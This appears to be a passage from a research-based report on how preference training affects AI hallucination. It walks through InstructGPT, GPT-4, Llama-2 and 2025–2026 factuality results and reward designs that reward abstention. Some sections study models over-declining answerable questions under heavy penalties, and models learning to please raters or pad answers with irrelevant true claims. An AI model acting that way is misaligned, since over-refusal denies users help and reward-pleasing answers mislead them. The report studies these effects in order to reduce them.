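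With the instruction, InstructGPT gave false answers to 39.0% of the questions, compared with 14.8% for the fine-tuned model and 5.6% for the plain variant. The order changed again when the researchers kept the instruction but left out the sample questions. InstructGPT's answers were then true 81.5% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 66.5%. It is unclear why a few sample questions matter so much. Such large swings are a good reason not to rely on any single TruthfulQA result, including the doubling in OpenAI's announcement.

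The improvement also depended on model size. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The larger models' gain over GPT-3 might come partly from the test itself, since its designers picked many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. But Ouyang and colleagues found nearly as large a gain on the remaining questions.

One plausible reason RLHF would help on TruthfulQA and hurt on closed-domain tasks is that the errors are of different kinds. Many raters know that coughing will not stop a heart attack, or can find out in a minute, and the correct answer appears in the pretraining data. An extra detail in a summary is much easier to overlook, and an invented returns policy is more like this second kind of error.

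### Where the 40% figure came from

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model scored "40% higher than our latest GPT-3.5" on internal factuality tests. This is the source of the popular claim that RLHF cut GPT-4's factual errors by 40%, but both models had been through RLHF. In discussing another test, OpenAI described the RLHF process as the same for both. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the change in the underlying model, whereas a test of RLHF would keep the model the same and change the training.

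A 40% higher score also doesn't necessarily mean 40% fewer errors, because the reduction in errors depends on the starting score. OpenAI elsewhere put GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 at 19 percentage points for questions without a supplied text. If both figures describe the same tests, GPT-3.5 scored about 48% and GPT-4 about 67%, so errors fell by roughly 36%. If GPT-3.5 had scored 20%, a 40% higher score would have been 28%, and errors would have fallen by only 10%.

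OpenAI reported a larger lead for GPT-4, 29 points, on closed-domain tasks. That figure is more relevant to a chatbot that answers from a company's documents, but it too compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

Early news coverage, such as Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* (2023), correctly reported the 40% as an advantage over GPT-3.5. The Axios article also described a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to spread misinformation when prompted to. The two results are compatible because a model can get better at both answering honest questions and carrying out dishonest requests.

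Later retellings left out GPT-3.5 and credited RLHF. Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content* cites, in a footnote, a source claiming that RLHF "can reduce factual errors by 40% (GPT-4)". In 2026 an AI model checked the wiki's sentence against that source and rated the sentence partly supported. The check could not have exposed the mistake because it was in the source itself.

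IBM's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?* claims that RLHF doubled GPT-4's accuracy on adversarial questions. This claim is based on a comparison of the model's accuracy before and after RLHF.

### GPT-4 before and after feedback training

GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before RLHF, but far ahead afterwards. OpenAI reported an accuracy of around 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version. After RLHF, the model avoided familiar sayings such as "you can't teach an old dog new tricks", though it still missed some details. When asked for the surname of an American guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

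OpenAI credited this gain to measures aimed at hallucinations, so it is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary preference ratings. The company collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, and added comparisons labeled for factual accuracy to the reward model's training data. For closed-domain tasks, GPT-4 generated the comparisons. It wrote an answer, listed any invented claims, rewrote the answer without them, and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times if invented claims remained. OpenAI then trained the reward model on the original and corrected answers as a pair.

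This looks like a success for RLHF with the right comparisons, and it fits the earlier argument that the method teaches models whatever the raters notice. But OpenAI did not check whether its feedback data contained questions from TruthfulQA, and any overlap could have inflated the score. The 30% model is also described as "an earlier version", so it is unclear what else had changed.

GPT-4 became less well calibrated during the later stages of training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between its confidence in an option and how often that option was right grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

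One likely reason is that RLHF can lead a model to put nearly all its probability on an answer that raters only moderately prefer, so its probabilities reflect what raters like as well as what is likely to be true. OpenAI did not test this explanation, and its before-and-after comparison covers all of post-training, not just the feedback step.

RLHF did not make GPT-4 more knowledgeable either. According to OpenAI, it did not improve exam results, and it made them worse unless OpenAI worked to prevent that. The gain on TruthfulQA therefore probably came from using existing knowledge differently, for example by choosing the correct answer over a popular but wrong one. That would not help a model answer questions about a shop's returns policy it has never seen.

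The loss of calibration makes the model's raw probabilities a poorer guide to which questions are doubtful and should go to a company's staff. Researchers have since developed corrections that can be applied to a finished model. *DiCal* (2026) describes one that leaves the model unchanged, but warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

### Llama-2 and the cost of detailed answers

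Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured factual accuracy at each stage of training. OpenAI has seldom published such measurements. They used Meta's Llama-2 models and trained them with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning. Models rather than people supplied the preferences, so the results are more about preference training in general than about human feedback.

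In a pilot study, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write biographies, with 500 people as subjects for training and 183 others for testing. Biographies that the model wrote with the help of retrieved documents had a FActScore of 55.4, meaning that a reference source supported 55.4% of their claims, compared with 39.1 for biographies written from memory. The table shows how the model performed without documents after training on the document-assisted biographies.

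| Training | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preferring its own more factual biographies to its less factual ones | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

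Training the model to prefer the better-sourced text did by far the most harm. The number of correct facts barely changed, but the number of false facts rose by almost half compared with imitation alone. The model seems to have learned to write the kind of detail that documents make possible, without having them. It improved modestly when it learned from its own more factual biographies, which contained only things it could already produce.

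The result supports including the returns page when a developer trains a model on staff corrections, because corrected answers, like the biographies written with documents, are better sourced. The pilot did not test training that includes the source.

In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model with a standard procedure. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people, then used the fine-tuned model to judge which of its own new answers were better. The first row below shows results for the pretrained model, which had five sample biographies to follow.

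| Llama-2 70B | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After standard preference training | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| After FLAME | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Meta's own chat version | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |

Most of Llama-2's fall in accuracy came from supervised fine-tuning, whereas the same step reduced invention in InstructGPT. The difference in tasks may explain this. InstructGPT's examples trained it to stay within a supplied text, while Llama-2 had to answer without one, and its examples may have contained facts absent from its earlier training. The measures also differ, as one counts answers containing any invention and the other counts individual claims.

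The preference step then lowered the score by another 2.4 points and made the biographies 22% longer. On two sets of more varied factual questions, it raised the score by 3.0 points on one and lowered it by 1.5 on the other. The number of false facts per answer rose for the biographies and both question sets. The longer answers would have given a customer more true facts as well as more false ones.

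FLAME, Lin and colleagues' alternative, first has the model identify instructions that call for facts. For those, it trains the model on answers the pretrained model wrote and supplements the ordinary preferences with a second reward based on checking claims against documents. FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than the standard procedure. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to general instructions and favored FLAME's 51.2% of the time, so the gain did not make the model less helpful. FLAME still scored 5.2 points below the pretrained model, though it gave far more correct facts.

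Meta trained its chat version on proprietary data, and it is the closest model in the study to a commercial chatbot. It had the lowest score and the most false facts. Lin and colleagues did not have its intermediate versions, so they could not tell which stage of Meta's training caused these results.

### Hallucination rates from 2025 to late 2026

Accuracy has not improved steadily since then. In 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of facts about people, o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses. That was three times the rate of the earlier model o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. Some of the difference was to be expected because o4-mini is a smaller and cheaper model, but o3 also hallucinated more than o1.

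Loss of knowledge does not seem to explain the result for o3. An unsigned compilation, *SimpleQA Failure Analysis*, lists SimpleQA accuracy of 42.6% for o1 and 49.4% for o3. SimpleQA is a different test from the one behind the o3 result, so the comparison is loose, but o3 apparently had more factual knowledge than o1 and still gave more invented answers. It may have answered more of the questions it should have declined.

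gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI lists as the successor to o4-mini, reversed the rise. The earlier breakdown of the two models' SimpleQA results showed that it gave far fewer wrong answers because it declined far more questions, not because it got more right.

Accuracy has improved along with abstention. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares models on real ChatGPT questions when they can search the web, so it belongs with the results for models that have documents, but it also includes the number of correct claims per response, which most published hallucination rates leave out. The share of claims that were incorrect fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, while correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. These figures work out at about 1.1 false claims per response for o3 and 0.3 for gpt-5-thinking, a drop too large for shorter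 answers to explain.

Later figures are lower still, but they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. AIGazine reports from OpenAI's documentation that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, so GPT-5.1 was worse than the model it replaced. GPT-5 Thinking's rate was 4.5% in the earlier chart, which suggests that OpenAI changed the questions, the grading or the model version. The shares of responses with at least one major error were much higher, at 5.8% for GPT-5.2, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. These shares probably matter more to a company, because a customer acts on a whole answer.

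The best models of 2026 correctly answer many more hard questions without documents than those of a year earlier. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of those questions and got 54.1% of its attempts right, or about 19% of the total. Mythos Preview also scored 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, the independent test on which GPT-5 scored 39%.

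Rare facts remain difficult for models. ECLeKTic tests them on information from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview got 12.1% of these questions wrong and replied that it was unsure on 55.2%. Of the questions it did answer, it got about 27% wrong, and a small shop's rules are even rarer than these facts. In a separate test, Mythos Preview handled questions with false premises honestly 80.0% of the time, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. So a customer who asks how to claim a student discount that does not exist might still get a misleading reply fairly often, although the test's questions are deliberately hard.

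None of these changes can be credited to human feedback alone, because developers alter the pretraining data, the model's size, the example answers and the rewards between releases. Many models can now also reason before they answer, a skill that OpenAI teaches with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment improvements in the company's newest generation of models, ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. It also states that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the tests and graders change.

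OpenAI has trained its models on human feedback since InstructGPT, including o3 and o4-mini, whose rate of invented answers rose in 2025, and GPT-5, whose rate fell. The use of human feedback therefore cannot explain why the rate rose and then fell. Changes in what the feedback rewarded might explain it, but testing that would require scores from before and after the feedback step for each model.

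### The size of each measured effect

In the table, "yes" means that the two versions differ only in the feedback or preference step.

| Study | Comparison | Isolates the step? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3 and finished InstructGPT | No | Closed-domain outputs with an invention | 41% to 21% (17% in OpenAI's announcement) |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Before and after RLHF | Yes | Closed-domain outputs with an invention | 7.8% to 17.2% |
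| InstructGPT, 2022 | Before and after RLHF | Yes | TruthfulQA score | 20.6% to 41.3% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both after RLHF | No | Internal factuality score | 19 points higher, or "40%" |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Earlier version and version with measures against hallucination | Unclear | TruthfulQA accuracy | About 30% to 60% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Before and after all post-training | Partly | Average calibration gap | 0.7 to 7.4 points |
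| Llama-2 7B, 2024 | Before and after preferring text written with documents | Yes, with preferences from models | FActScore, biographies | 35.7 to 23.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, 2024 | Before and after preferring its own more factual text | Yes, with preferences from models | FActScore, biographies | 37.9 to 41.6 |
| Llama-2 70B, 2024 | Before and after standard preference training | Yes, with preferences from models | FActScore, biographies | 44.7 to 42.3 |
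| Llama-2 70B, 2024 | Standard procedure and FLAME | No, both stages differ | FActScore, biographies | 42.3 to 47.9 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o1 and o4-mini | No | Responses with a hallucination, PersonQA | About 16% to 48% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini | No | Wrong answers, share of all SimpleQA questions | 75% to 26% |

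## Training that rewards correct facts and admitting ignorance

If raters like the Comfort Guarantee, RLHF trains a model to offer it again. Some developers have therefore replaced the raters' preference with a reward from software that checks whether the statements in an answer are true. FLAME, which used such a reward for part of its training, made Llama-2's biographies more accurate than standard preference training did.

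### From an answer to a reward

Wang and colleagues built a typical pipeline for their December 2025 study of short and long answers. The model being trained writes several replies to the same question. A second language model splits each reply into separate claims and compares each one with a reference text.

The reply about the worn boots makes at least four claims: the shop has a Comfort Guarantee, it lasts 45 days, it covers worn footwear, and this customer will get a full refund. The returns page supports none of them. The pipeline then calculates

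reward = S − 0.2 × F − 0.2 × T

S is 1 if the reference supports every claim and 0 if any claim is unsupported. F is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. T measures how little detail an answer gives, and is 1 for no extra detail, 0.5 for some relevant detail and 0 for rich detail.

The Comfort Guarantee reply scores 0, however friendly it sounds. "We take back only unworn shoes, within 30 days" scores 0.8. A fuller reply that also covers postage and refunds scores 1 if the page supports every detail and 0 if any detail is invented. Adding detail therefore raises the expected score only when the model has more than an 80% chance of getting every detail right.

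Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a model by making replies that score above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely. It does not need a reward model trained on people's choices.

### How sure a chatbot should be before it answers

For short questions, a developer can set the rewards so that guessing stops paying at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

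p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives this threshold for three kinds of question, using assumed values of L.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if confidence is above | Average reward for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Care of leather | 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| Refunds | 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

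A wrong refund promise here costs nine times what a right answer earns, so a chatbot that is 80% sure should pass the question to a member of staff. That handover also has a cost, because it takes staff time. If a wrong answer costs L and a handover costs h, both as multiples of what a right answer earns, the chatbot should answer only when its confidence is above (L − h)/(1 + L). With h at 0.5, the threshold for refunds falls from 90% to 85%.

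Rewarding correct facts and admissions of ignorance gives a model an incentive to be accurate, but doesn't give it the knowledge to do so. A model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 90% will still make false promises.

### A check that looks bad until the test penalizes errors

Kalai and colleagues used this scoring rule to examine why developers might reject a method that reduces invented answers. They gave four frontier models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, then added a simple consistency check. In this check, the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

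The wrong-answer figures in the table are calculated from the published scores, and each arrow runs from the result without the check to the result with it. For the last column, the researchers told the models that abstaining would earn half the credit of a right answer, which creates the same incentive as L = 1.

| Model | Right answers, scoring not stated | Wrong answers, scoring not stated | Score at L = 1, scoring stated |
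|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but also lowered its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might have dropped the check. When the scoring was stated, the same check improved every model's score.

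Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer was not enough to make them cautious. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. SimpleQA's questions are harder than most that a shop's customers ask, but the models took far too many risks at a penalty of 9, which matches the refund example.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A shop could state one in its instructions to the model, but the experiment suggests that the shop should not rely on the model to follow it.

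### Correcting the preferences

Early work on factual rewards kept preference training but used automated fact-checking instead of human raters to choose the better answer. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a Llama model write several biographies of the same person. GPT-3.5 split them into claims, and a smaller model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The researchers labelled the biography with the larger share of supported claims as the preferred one, then trained the Llama model on these preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO).

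Cost was a major reason to automate the choice. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes per biography. Their 7-billion-parameter model made 58% fewer factual errors than Llama-2-chat in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions. Meta had trained Llama-2-chat with its own RLHF, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the new step. However, training based on checks against Wikipedia produced more correct statements and fewer wrong ones than supervised fine-tuning alone.

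In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model scores unfamiliar subjects much as the unfamiliar examples in its training data were scored. If those scores were mostly high, it will also give a high score to a made-up biography of an unfamiliar person. Scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low, because they train the chatbot to produce more invented claims. Kang and colleagues therefore trained "conservative" reward models that avoid giving high scores to unfamiliar material. Language models trained with these wrote factual long answers more reliably.

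They also ran an early test of how the penalty for abstaining affects a model's answers. One Llama-2 model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Another was scored the same way but lost nothing for abstaining, so answering raised its expected score only when it was more than 60% likely to be right. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more often and the second abstained more often.

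In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (January 2026), Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues corrected ordinary preference data. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer in a large collection of pairs as factual or hallucinated. Where the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was not, the researchers swapped the two. They also strengthened the training signal for pairs in which only one answer was factual.

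Ordinary DPO on this kind of data raised the hallucination rate, as a share of all responses, in five of the seven models tested. The repaired version lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, while ordinary DPO lowered it only to 30.2%. The repaired version raised the smallest Gemma model's rate from 9.8% to 11.6%, though ordinary DPO raised it further, to 14.2%.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which are scored without that grader, Qwen2.5-14B chose the single correct answer 58.5% of the time after training, up from 50.0%.

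### Paying nothing for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, answering therefore earns more than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Ordinary reinforcement learning on factual questions gives −1 to everything except a right answer, including abstentions, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

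The researchers trained on one set of questions, then tested on that set's test questions and on three other sets. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average results across all four sets when it was given retrieved documents. All figures are shares of all questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
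| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL gave wrong answers 28.9 percentage points less often than ordinary reinforcement learning, a reduction of about 61%. It also gave right answers 7.8 points less often, losing roughly one right answer for every four wrong ones avoided. That is a good trade-off for a shop that worries about false refund promises. RLHF lowered the untrained model's rate of wrong answers by only 4.5 points. Without documents, RLHF raised that rate from 53.1% to 57.8%, while TruthRL cut it to 20.5%.

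Raising the reward for abstention reduced wrong answers, as expected from the threshold. On the collection used for training, 26.9% of answers were wrong with a reward of −0.5 (a threshold of 25%), 19.4% with a reward of 0, and 15.8% with a reward of 0.5 (a threshold of 75%). Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points, but it also reduced right answers by 6.1 points.

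Wang and colleagues' December 2025 study used a much gentler rule for short questions, giving 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, guessing scores better on average than refusing whenever the answer has more than a 10% chance of being right. Even so, the training cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on SimpleQA from 70.6% of all questions to 13.0%. Right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%, so the model had mostly learned to refuse.

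On TriviaQA, an easier quiz, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. A second model, MiMo-7B, showed a sharp drop in wrong answers on TriviaQA in the first 40 steps of training, and its right answers rose substantially only afterwards, so learning to decline seems to be much easier than learning to answer correctly.

### One model for several levels of risk

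A shop wants its chatbot to be more cautious about refunds than about opening hours, so a fixed penalty does not suit both. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. Given a target of 0.9, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

An earlier attempt had failed, and He and colleagues traced the failure to how GRPO scales rewards. The method usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose half the replies to a question are wrong and half are abstentions. The rewards are −1 and 0 with a penalty of 1, and −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9. After the division, both penalties give the same signal, −1 for the wrong replies and +1 for the abstentions, so the larger penalty doesn't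 discourage wrong replies any more strongly.

Removing the division fixed this, but the researchers also had to shrink the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight tests, and its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

That is the most useful late-2026 result for a company, because the company could set the caution level itself. But 81% is short of the 90% the prompt required. The gap was wider on obscure facts. Averaged over all targets, the model scored −0.107 on SimpleQA Verified, where never answering would have scored zero. A version with 30 billion parameters scored −0.132. Ordinary reinforcement learning did worse, at −0.213 and −0.309, so the method reduced overconfidence about rare facts but did not eliminate it.

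### When other researchers repeated the experiments

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) was the first independent reproduction of five factuality training methods, including FLAME. None reproduced in full. FLAME again improved factual accuracy, but the claim that it did so without reducing helpfulness did not reproduce. A judge preferred its answers to those from standard training only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%. The researchers had to replace some unreleased models and the original judge, which may explain part of the difference.

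They then applied all five methods to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested the resulting models on the same questions. None of the methods gave a substantial gain over the original model. The statistically significant improvements were one small gain in biographies and an artifact of a method that had taught the model to give one-word answers.

These results are a serious warning, but they are limited because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, used smaller training budgets than the original work, and updated only small added components of the model. They also did not include TruthRL among the five methods they tested.

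Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also found no consistent gains from reinforcement learning, this time with Qwen3-14B and a modest budget. They had more success training a separate selector to judge the unchanged model's answers. The selector released answers to 30.9% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the original model's own confidence, and the error rate among released answers was 14.5% instead of 23.0%. On a second collection of questions, which it had not been trained on, the selector did worse than never answering.

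A selector is attractive for a shop that rents its model because the selector needs only the question and the proposed answer. However, Terven and colleagues tested the selector only on answers from the model it was built from. A shop would also need its own labeled examples.

### Answers that say less, or say too much

A reward that penalizes unsupported claims but not missing ones favors short answers. After the December 2025 training, 75.7% of the claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies were correct, up from 28.7%, but each biography contained 8.0 claims on average, down from 16.6. The share of fully correct responses rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, which overstates the improvement because outright refusals also counted as fully correct. People who read the trained models' output found that Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of these requests.

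The same group returned to the problem in August 2026 with *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave each question a checklist of the points a good answer should cover. For the worn boots, a checklist might require the time limit and the rule on wear, and list the cost of postage as optional. The table shows how different rewards affected Qwen3-4B, averaged over four tests.

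| Reward | Answers with no unsupported claim | Checklist coverage (0 to 1) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and preference combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Half of the combined reward depended on full support, 40% on the checklist and 10% on beating an answer from the untrained model. It improved support and coverage only modestly, and an answer with an invented claim could still get up to half the maximum reward. The support figures are low partly because one test asked for biographies from memory, and almost every answer contained errors. The combined reward looks like a sensible compromise for general advice, but a shop would do better with the strict reward and a short answer for refund terms.

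Rewarding detail can also reward irrelevant facts. One method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced bases most of its reward on the number of supported claims, with little regard to whether they answer the question. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which appeared in about 36% of the trained model's biographies. Other methods that produced long answers had such claims at least as often, so there is no sign that this reward taught the model to add them, but it did little to discourage them. A reply about worn boots could score well under such a reward by giving correct facts about leather without stating the returns rule.

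### Declining questions the model could answer

A high penalty for wrong answers can train a model to decline nearly every question. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered about 70% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly before training. At a penalty of about 2.3, answering and abstaining would bring such a model the same average reward. At four times that penalty, about 9.4, the trained model declined at least 99% of the problems, including every one it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

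Under the scoring rule, the model should have kept answering those. Instead, training appears to have made it less likely to answer any problem before it learned to tell which ones it could solve. When the penalty was about 2.9, only slightly above break-even, the model's accuracy rose during training and it still answered 94% of the problems.

The refund example uses a penalty of 9, close to the one that made this model stop answering. A developer might therefore start with a low penalty and raise it as accuracy improves, though the experiment did not test that schedule.

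*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward of 0 for any answer that contains an error and 1 for everything else, including an honest "I don't know". It relies on a penalty for drifting from the starting model to stop the chatbot from declining every question. Suppose a model starts out answering 50% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and declines the other 10%. Ideal training under these rewards removes nearly all the wrong answers and keeps the five-to-one ratio of right answers to declined questions, so the model ends up answering correctly about 83% of the time and declining about 17%. If it started with 5% right, 85% wrong and 10% declined, it would end up declining two thirds of the time.

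### When the checker is wrong

The reward is only as reliable as the software that checks the claims. In the HARPO experiments, the small grader missed 35% of responses with inventions. If a checker misses the same share of wrong answers and the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance falls from 90% to about 85%, which is tolerable.

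False alarms do far more damage. If the checker rejects 10% of right answers, a right answer earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, so the model can't earn more by answering than by abstaining, even when it knows the answer.

False alarms are common. Amatya and colleagues had two people independently label 300 claims that an automatic checker had already judged against web search results. Where the two people agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. This is partly because the checker gives a true claim the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. The results also depend on the source, and the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points when biographies were checked against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web.

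Thorough checking also takes a lot of work. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) calculate that even a small training run of 100 steps can require 24,000 checks of individual sentences. Their less demanding method counts how often the subject and object of a sentence occur near each other in Wikipedia. In a sample of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

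The method took less than a fifth of the training time of its closest competitor and improved accuracy on every standard test. But its reward for the final answer penalizes a refusal as heavily as a mistake, so the model has no incentive to admit ignorance.

### What the shop still has to supply

None of these public sources contains a small shop's returns policy. A check against Wikipedia would probably find no support for either the invented 45-day guarantee or the real 30-day limit, so training on the results would discourage both equally. Tian and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that checking against references may not work in niche domains without good texts.

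A developer can get around this by training the model to stay within whatever text it receives. Wang and colleagues did so in December 2025 with 2,000 web documents and questions about them. This training can carry over to a returns page the model has never seen, but the shop has to provide the page. In the TruthRL results, retrieved documents raised the trained Llama model's right answers from 31.0% to 44.4% of all questions, while its wrong answers fell only slightly, from 20.5% to 18.8%.

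People also have to set the rules behind the reward, such as that a false refund promise loses nine times as many points as a right answer earns, that a handover loses half a point, and that an answer about returns must mention the condition of the shoes. Language models can draft the checklists, as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did for the August 2026 experiments, but they can't determine how much a false promise would cost a particular business.

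People also need to check the checker's work, which is harder than it sounds. The two people who labeled claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on only 78% of them. A shop's staff should find it easier to agree, because they can compare each claim with one short page. They would need to look for invented claims that the checker missed and also read the claims it rejected, since some of those are true and training would teach the chatbot to withhold them.
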